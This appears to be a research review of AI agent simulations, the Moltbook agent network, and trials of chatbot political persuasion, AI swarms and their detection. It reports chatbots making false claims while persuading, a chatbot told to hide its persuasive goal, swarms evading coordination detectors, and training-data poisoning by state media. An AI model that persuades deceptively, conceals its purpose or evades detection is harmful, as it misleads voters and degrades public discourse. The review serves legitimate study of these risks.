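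Ranking interventions in a simulation works only if the simulation exaggerates all their effects by a similar amount. Suppose showing people their neighbors' opinions moves support by 2 points and a good argument moves it by 4. Agents that conform too much might move 8 points after seeing their neighbors' opinions and 5 after the argument, which reverses the order. This is a realistic worry because the studies above found that agents respond too much to others and cannot predict which comments people find convincing. *This human study did not involve human subjects* warns that simulated rankings are less precise than they look, and that only human data can show by how much.

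Critics have three main objections:

- **Unknown causes.** Pohl and colleagues warn that if agents reach realistic opinions by an unrealistic process, an intervention that works on them may fail on people.
- **Sensitivity to prompts.** Michailidis and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their full personas, remove parts of them one at a time, and try other wordings and models.
- **Weak validation.** Most comparisons with people use survey answers given at one moment, as *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) points out. These don't test how opinions change.

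The evidence supports using simulations to generate hypotheses, but not to replace the human trials that would test them.

### A social network of real agents

A simulation that fails to match people could still describe how AI agents behave together. Researchers can check this outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities. People set up the agents, typically with an open-source program called OpenClaw. At a regular interval, which soon became 30 minutes, each agent downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook and follows them, for example by reading its feed and perhaps commenting.

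Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs that the agents were influencing one another by using embeddings to compare the meaning of their posts. After an initial burst, the average meaning barely changed from day to day, but individual posts stayed varied and didn't become more alike. The stable average is weak evidence of a shared culture, because an average over thousands of posts changes little as long as the mix of topics stays the same.

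Individual agents showed no sign of influence either. After an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its previous 20 had been. Agents' posts also didn't become more like their own most successful ones. A few agents received much more attention than others on any given day, but they were different agents on different days. When the researchers asked the agents to name influential users, the agents didn't agree, and some answers referred to things that didn't exist.

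Two later studies used larger samples of posts and comments. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents for a month, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. Both found very little conversation. Only about 3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. *Form Without Function* also found that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, and that 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to what they replied to.

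They also found that 93% of agents with at least five actions had stopped acting before the 40 days ended. This may explain some of Li and colleagues' results, since lasting leaders are unlikely to emerge when almost no agents stay active.

### Where the Moltbook studies disagree

Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards, while Li and colleagues found no adaptation to feedback. The results differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Feng and colleagues compared each agent's posts with the persona in its profile. After an agent's most upvoted post, the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71% of the 9,214 agents tested moved away from their persona. Li and colleagues tested whether agents moved towards the kind of post that earned votes. An agent can move away from its persona without doing that.

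The upvotes may not have caused this drift, because similarity to the persona also fell during agents' first week, from 0.509 to 0.476, when measured without regard to votes. Comparing each agent's posts before and after a randomly chosen post would show how much similarity falls regardless of upvotes. The personas also predicted behavior poorly from the beginning. Feng and colleagues set a threshold that 5% of randomly matched personas and texts would pass, and only 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments passed it.

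Feng and colleagues also report that agents post more after a success. They measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. If an agent has $n$ posts and the best one is equally likely to be any of them, this share averages

$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

which is 33% for three posts and 48% for twenty. The measured share fell from about 60% for the most popular agents to 35% for those in the middle. The 35% is about what chance would produce for agents with three posts, so only the most popular agents show a possible effect.

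Li and colleagues' test compares an agent's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring posts. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 54% of posts received no upvotes, so many agents may have had too little feedback to learn from.

The studies also disagree about norms. In February, automated posts for creating a digital token flooded the site and made up 57% of all posts in Feng and colleagues' data. They found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of these complained about it. They interpret this as agents enforcing norms. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no enforcement, partly because agents almost never used downvotes. Both can be right, since some agents did complain. But there was only about one such complaint for every 2,000 token posts, and there is no evidence that the complaints changed what anyone posted.

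Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that the instruction files, not social pressure, determine what agents do. Agents rarely upvoted comments or returned to their own posts, for example, and for most of the period neither action was a step in the file. However, the effects they attribute to particular changes are less convincing:

- After Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Almost all the remaining actions were posts, so other actions fell from about 29 to 0.4. A limit of 20 comments can't explain so large a fall.
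- After a rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the main community, such posts fell by 83%. But their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means that total posting fell by about 80%. The rule itself probably had little effect.

The token flood happened at around the same time as both changes and may have distorted both comparisons.

### Human operators and duplicated accounts

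Every agent on Moltbook has an owner who can write its persona or tell it what to post, although Li and colleagues describe the platform as having no human users in the loop. *The Moltbook Illusion*, an analysis by Ning Li cited by Feng and colleagues, used the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity and found that people had started many of the viral events. A post that looks like an agent's spontaneous opinion may therefore express its owner's view.

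The number of independent operators is also unknown. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents controlled only one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had no profile picture or description, and one person could have created many of them. Six of the ten agents that produced the most harmful content may share an operator or a script, since each produced 13,000 to 16,000 harmful items, with a harmful share of 64% to 65%.

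Duplicate agents can create the appearance of social influence. A hundred agents running the same script will write alike without reading one another, and a researcher might mistake their shared format for a norm. Even without duplicates, Moltbook is one network, so it counts as a single run however many agents it has.

### Which simulated findings appear in each setting

The table compares the main simulated findings with the evidence from people and from Moltbook.

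| Finding in simulations | People | Moltbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinions converge quickly | Much less | Posts stay varied, but these studies didn't track stances |
| Agents move towards others' opinions | Yes, but less strongly | No sign of this after agents comment on a post |
| Starting opinions matter little | No, people often keep them | Not tested |
| A committed minority can overturn a convention | Yes, at about a quarter of the group in one experiment | Not tested |
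| Networks divide by party | Yes, but less than with full personas | Not tested |
| Groups develop conventions | Yes | Recurring formats, which scripts could also explain |

The simulations tend to get the direction of effects in people right but their size wrong. They match Moltbook, a live agent network, less well, since even their most basic finding, that agents influence one another, does not appear there.

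Moltbook's agents may not influence one another because their task differs from the one in simulations. In a simulation, software puts the neighbors' opinions into each agent's prompt and asks for a revised opinion. On Moltbook, nobody asks an agent to reconsider its opinion, and the agent may not remember what it read. Li and colleagues list memory as a feature of the platform's agents, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say that the agents have no lasting memory between sessions. The lack of influence on Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that deployed agents resist persuasion. Company systems in which several agents read one another's answers and agree on a decision are much closer to the simulations.

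## AI persuasion of people at scale

Simulated agents change their opinions more readily than people do, so a simulation is a poor guide to how many people an AI campaign would persuade. Randomized trials directly measure how much people's opinions change. Researchers ask people for their opinions, randomly assign them to a chatbot that argues for one side or to a comparison group, and then ask again.

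In an influential early trial, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they could still measure the effect two months later. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a follow-up study found this also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so trust in AI doesn't explain the effect. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

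### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Their opinions moved an average of 9.4 points further than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

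GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a single 200-word message, a difference of 2.94 points. This implies effects of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. Agents in most simulated networks only exchange posts, so the single-message effect is the closer comparison.

The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
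| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the individual | 0.43 |

Tailoring had the smallest effect, although many warnings about AI persuasion focus on it. Picking the best draft raised the effect of a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a persuasive chatbot doesn't require a large company's resources.

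Most of these gains seem to come from the number of factual claims a model makes. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. But models that made more claims also made more false ones. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. This combination made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 inaccurate claims. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%, or about 0.9 inaccurate claims.

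The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade. Telling a large Llama model to make up information increased its share of false claims but not its effect on opinions. The false claims are more likely a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it has.

### Voters in three elections

Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies that people rarely think about. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) tested this with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Each participant exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

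In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him according to Waldron, or 2.3 points according to one of the researchers, who spoke to Polskie Radio. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris.

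About one in 25 participants in the United States and one in 10 in Canada and Poland also changed how they said they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). David Rand, one of the senior researchers, pointed out that saying how you will vote is not the same as voting that way.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that about a third of the chatbots' persuasive effect remained after a month. They also note that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

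### Compared with advertisements and human experts

Campaigns can buy advertisements or hire people instead of using chatbots, so it is useful to compare chatbots with those alternatives. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with campaign videos in two experiments with 10,417 people and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness.

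A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. This time the chatbots did better. They increased the share of people supporting in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. They increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video from the earlier study, after an adjustment for differences between the samples.

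The researchers attribute the improvement to the newer models' greater capabilities, but the instructions also changed. The 2025 prompts included instructions to write simply, listen and build rapport, and the chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words. In the first of the two 2026 experiments, the instructions were to persuade, in some cases with information, and the chatbot typically wrote 614 words. If the number of claims drives persuasion, some of the improvement may come from writing more. Asking for information didn't always increase persuasion. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

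*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against human persuaders. It includes 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a subject unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Effect, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
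| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

(The AI figure comes from adding its lead over the online workers to their score.)

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place.

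The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of 294 words almost instantly. It then matched the coached debaters. The limit also reduced its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

This result applies to text. The study didn't test whether a debater would still lose in a spoken conversation, where people can say more in the same time, or whether the AI would beat a friend or a family doctor.

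### How long the effect lasts, and whether people act on it

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the fading probably happens early. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If each month left 40% of the previous month's effect, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the later study found about 15%. People therefore seem to drift only partway back towards their earlier opinions, a kind of retention that most simulated agents lack.

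Conversations with AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

The chatbot versions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Giving information about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined several techniques. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. A trial that measures only opinions can therefore miss supporters whom the AI persuaded to act.

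In the comparison with human experts, the AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. It increased the amount participants donated out of a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Facing several agents at once

All these trials paired one person with one persuader, whereas the simulations in earlier sections concern groups. In an experiment by Song and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, people changed their opinions more after interacting with several agents than with one. This result alone doesn't show that the agents' agreement persuaded anyone, because several agents can also offer more arguments.

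Suppose one person reads five claims from one agent, and another reads five from each of three agents, with no repeats. The second person reads ten more claims. At 0.30 points per claim, those would add 3 points even if that person ignored how many agents agreed.

An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects:

- One agent makes five claims.
- One agent makes fifteen claims.
- Three agents share the same fifteen claims between them.
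- Three agents all make the same five claims.

If three agents making a total of fifteen claims changed people's opinions more than one agent making fifteen, the difference would come from the number of agents. Comparing three agents that all make the same five claims with one agent that makes those five would show how much agreement adds without new arguments. Participants would also need to believe that the agents were independent, since agreement among three copies of one chatbot is weaker evidence of wide support than agreement among three strangers.

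### The arithmetic of scale

A trial measures the effect on people who have already agreed to talk. To estimate what a campaign would achieve, multiply four numbers:

$$\text{lasting effect}=N\times e\times d\times r$$

Here $N$ is the number of people the campaign reaches, $e$ is the share who engage with the chatbot, $d$ is the effect on those who do, and $r$ is the share of the effect that remains later.

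The value of $d$ is one switched voting intention in 25 in the American results and one in 10 in the Canadian and Polish results. For $r$, the table uses one third, the share of the attitude change that remained after a month, and assumes that switched voting intentions fade at the same rate. None of the trials measured $e$ outside a paid survey, so the table shows three possible values for a campaign that reaches a million people.

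| Share who engage | US: switch at once | US: after a month | Canada and Poland: switch at once | Canada and Poland: after a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 40,000 | 13,000 | 100,000 | 33,000 |
| 10% | 4,000 | 1,300 | 10,000 | 3,300 |
| 1% | 400 | 130 | 1,000 | 330 |

The unknown share of people who would engage with the chatbot matters more than anything the trials measured. If that share is 1% rather than 10%, the result is ten times smaller, whereas the AI was only about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters. Participants in the trial with debaters received about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid, and Rand calls getting people to engage a high bar.

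People may also avoid such chatbots on principle. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of campaign outreach by people and by AI. It argues that AI outreach may reach far fewer people if they dislike it. Those who do engage may mostly agree already. The effect on opinions would then shrink, but the effect on signatures might not, since it came mainly from existing supporters.

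An advertisement has a smaller effect on each person than a chatbot does, but it doesn't require anyone to join a conversation. If everyone sees the ad, the figures from Chen, Kalla and Le imply that a chatbot would have to engage 67% of people to match the ad's overall effect on immigration (13.5/20.3) and 43% to match it on the minimum wage (5.9/13.6).

Chatbots have more of an advantage on cost. In 2025 Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of getting people's attention. They judged that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily. If chatbots now persuade about one and a half times as many people at the same cost per conversation, the chatbot estimate falls to between $32 and $49.

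These figures assume that only one side campaigns. Suppose an electorate has equal numbers of likely Harris and Trump voters, and that each side's chatbot talks to everyone on the other side.

- If only the Harris side has a chatbot, the average voter moves 3.9/2, or about 2 points, towards Harris.
- If both sides have one, the average voter moves (3.9 − 1.51)/2, or 1.2 points, towards Harris. With Polskie Radio's figure of 2.3 for the Trump chatbot, it is 0.8.
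- If only 1% of people engage with either chatbot, the average movement is about 0.01 points.

The less persuasive side could also make up the difference by holding 1.7 to 2.6 times as many conversations. When both sides have equally good chatbots, the outcome therefore depends mostly on which side gets more people to talk to its chatbot. This calculation assumes that nobody hears from both chatbots and that the effects are additive.

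General-purpose chatbots don't face this obstacle, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week, some about politics. Anyone who controls such a chatbot, or can influence its training, doesn't need to persuade people to start a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most persuasive models could gain influence by deciding which positions those models will argue for. The trials tested deliberate persuasion, so they don't show how much a slight bias in everyday answers would change people's views.

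### How AI accounts could fabricate a consensus

Covert operators could avoid the problem of engagement in another way, by joining conversations that people are already having. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026, argue that coordinated AI accounts could make an opinion look far more popular than it is. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt as they go, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. The argument depends on six premises:

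1. *One operator can run thousands of convincing accounts.* The components exist, and small open models on ordinary computers can write political posts in the voice of an assigned persona. Running thousands of such accounts on a real platform for months is a harder task.
2. *The accounts can avoid detection.* Detectors of coordinated activity look for accounts whose behavior is suspiciously similar. Agents that write differently and post at different times would give them less to find. This is plausible, but the article cites no test of a swarm against a platform's current defenses.
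3. *The accounts can learn what works.* The researchers suggest that a swarm could run millions of small experiments with different messages. By a standard statistical rule, reliably telling a post that 1.1% of viewers like from one that 1.0% like takes about 166,000 views of each. A million such experiments would need more than 300 billion views, although larger differences take far fewer. Likes are also a poor measure of persuasion.
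4. *Readers take the accounts for independent people.* This matters because independent agreement is evidence. Suppose a reader thinks that strangers are right about a yes-or-no question 60% of the time. If ten independent strangers agree, the odds that they are right are $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. If one operator runs all ten accounts, the odds are at best 1.5 to 1.
5. *People follow what seems to be the majority view, more than they follow evidence.* People do conform to others in experiments, and a committed quarter of a group overturned a convention in one of them. But those participants earned money for matching their partners. The trials with chatbots show that factual claims matter a great deal, though nobody in them saw a crowd.
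6. *Platforms amplify the result.* Feeds that favor popular posts would show a fake consensus to more people. Schroeder and colleagues present this as a condition, and expect weaker effects on platforms that reward popularity less.

Fake accounts run by AI could do damage even if they persuaded hardly anyone. Once people know that many accounts may be fake, they may distrust real ones too. Journalists and officials who use social media to judge public opinion could also mistake a fake consensus for a real one.

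### What real influence operations have done

During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in the best-known influence operation before generative AI. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that just 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI could remove some of the limits on cost and speed that human operators faced. But making posts cheaper to produce doesn't necessarily mean that more people will see them.

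In October 2026 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of automation:

| Level | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| AI-assisted content | People use a model to write, translate or vary messages |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | People direct many fake accounts with different identities |
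| Adaptive campaigns | Agents change their messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision |
| Goal-revising swarms | Agents also change their intermediate goals and divide up the work themselves |

The documented cases they describe seem to belong to the first two levels. One state-backed campaign published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. A report on Rwanda identified a pro-government network on X that used AI.

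Hackenburg and colleagues cite 2026 reports, including one by Anthropic, that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. They give no figures for how many people took part or changed their minds.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect operations that combine AI and people to come before autonomous ones. AI would supply volume and translation, while people would supply judgment, local knowledge and trusted accounts. They focus on Africa, where an estimated 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Low internet use limits how many people a swarm of AI accounts could reach directly. But those online include many journalists, politicians and teachers, who may repeat a claim on the radio or in conversation, where listeners lack the clues that it came from fake accounts.

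Another tactic targets language models instead of people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. Some evidence suggests this could work. When Waight and colleagues (2026) trained open models further on Chinese state-coordinated media, the models became more favorable to Chinese institutions and leaders. Brockers and colleagues produced the same kind of change with climate messages. Such a change would reach everyone who used the model.

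### Detecting coordination and verifying people

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for coordinated behavior and to let outsiders audit the results. Looking for coordination avoids having to decide which opinions are true. But real protest movements also post in bursts and repeat slogans, so a detector can wrongly flag them as an AI swarm.

Even a good detector would wrongly flag many real people when swarm accounts are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to a swarm, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 900 swarm accounts and 9,990 real people, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to the swarm. A platform that removed every flagged account would mostly silence real people. Detectors may also work less well in languages with little training data, including many African ones, although AI accounts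 also write less convincingly in those languages.

The researchers suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms. This is a modest use of the field's simulations, because it requires realistic patterns of coordination but not agents that change their minds as people do. A detector trained on simulated swarms could still miss real ones that behave differently.

A platform could instead ask for proof that a person is behind each account, known as proof of personhood. Cryptographic methods could allow this without revealing the person's name. It would make running thousands of fake accounts more expensive, but Schroeder and colleagues list serious drawbacks: millions of people online have no identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents may also distrust any such system. Proof of personhood would do little against mixed operations,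 in which real people post what an AI wrote. The case for it is based on reasoning about costs rather than on a trial.

### Disclosure and warnings

Disclosure has better evidence, and how it is done matters. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The chatbot behaved the same way with everyone, but the researchers varied what participants saw on the screen.

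| What participants saw | Change in support, in points |
| --- | --- |
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of participants in each group knew they had been talking to an AI. Revealing the chatbot's purpose halved its effect. The disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign's methods and favor stronger penalties against it, so campaigns have little reason to reveal the purpose voluntarily.

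The disclosure quoted the instruction to hide the persuasive goal, which probably alarmed people more than a simple statement of purpose would have. Because the researchers tested the purpose, the method and this instruction together, they can't say which mattered. They also had no group without a persuasive conversation, so part of each change may come from answering the questions twice, though this doesn't affect the differences between the groups. The disclosure's effect could also weaken as people get used to such notices.

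*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning given before a conversation with a chatbot and, in one study, a warning that also described the chatbot's specific motives.

Suspicion can also make people less receptive to accurate information. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when correcting misconceptions about economics if people saw it as politically biased. A warning that made every chatbot less persuasive would also weaken the ones that reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

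### Company limits and the law

AI companies could train their models to refuse political persuasion, but they evidently hadn't done so for the models in the trials. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, in August 2025, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to persuade in every conversation. The OpenAI model that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used in 2026 also argued for its assigned policies, having been instructed not to reveal its goal. But in Nasim and Fay's simulation, Claude mostly refused to argue that a vaccine causes autism. Models may therefore refuse to promote a plain falsehood but still argue for one side of a political dispute.

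Stricter refusals would affect only people who depend on those companies' models. Others could use an open model and improve it as Hackenburg and colleagues did with the small Llama model.

Companies have more control over accuracy. In the trial with human experts, people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false (correlation 0.05). If audiences can't tell when claims are false, a persuasive chatbot's accuracy depends on the people who build and instruct it.

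Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied to chatbots since August 2, 2026, requires providers to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI. A similar label had no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest adding a duty to disclose persuasive intent, modeled on a separate EU regulation that requires political advertisements to name their sponsors. Regulators would need a way to check these disclosures, because a campaign could misstate its purpose.

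Article 5 goes further by banning AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

A chatbot that hides its purpose might count as deceptive, and the disclosure experiment suggests that hiding it can double the persuasive effect. But a regulator would also have to show significant harm, which is difficult when the average person's opinion moves a few points and most of the change fades within months. A chatbot that openly argues for one side with accurate facts would probably not fall under the ban, however persuasive it was.
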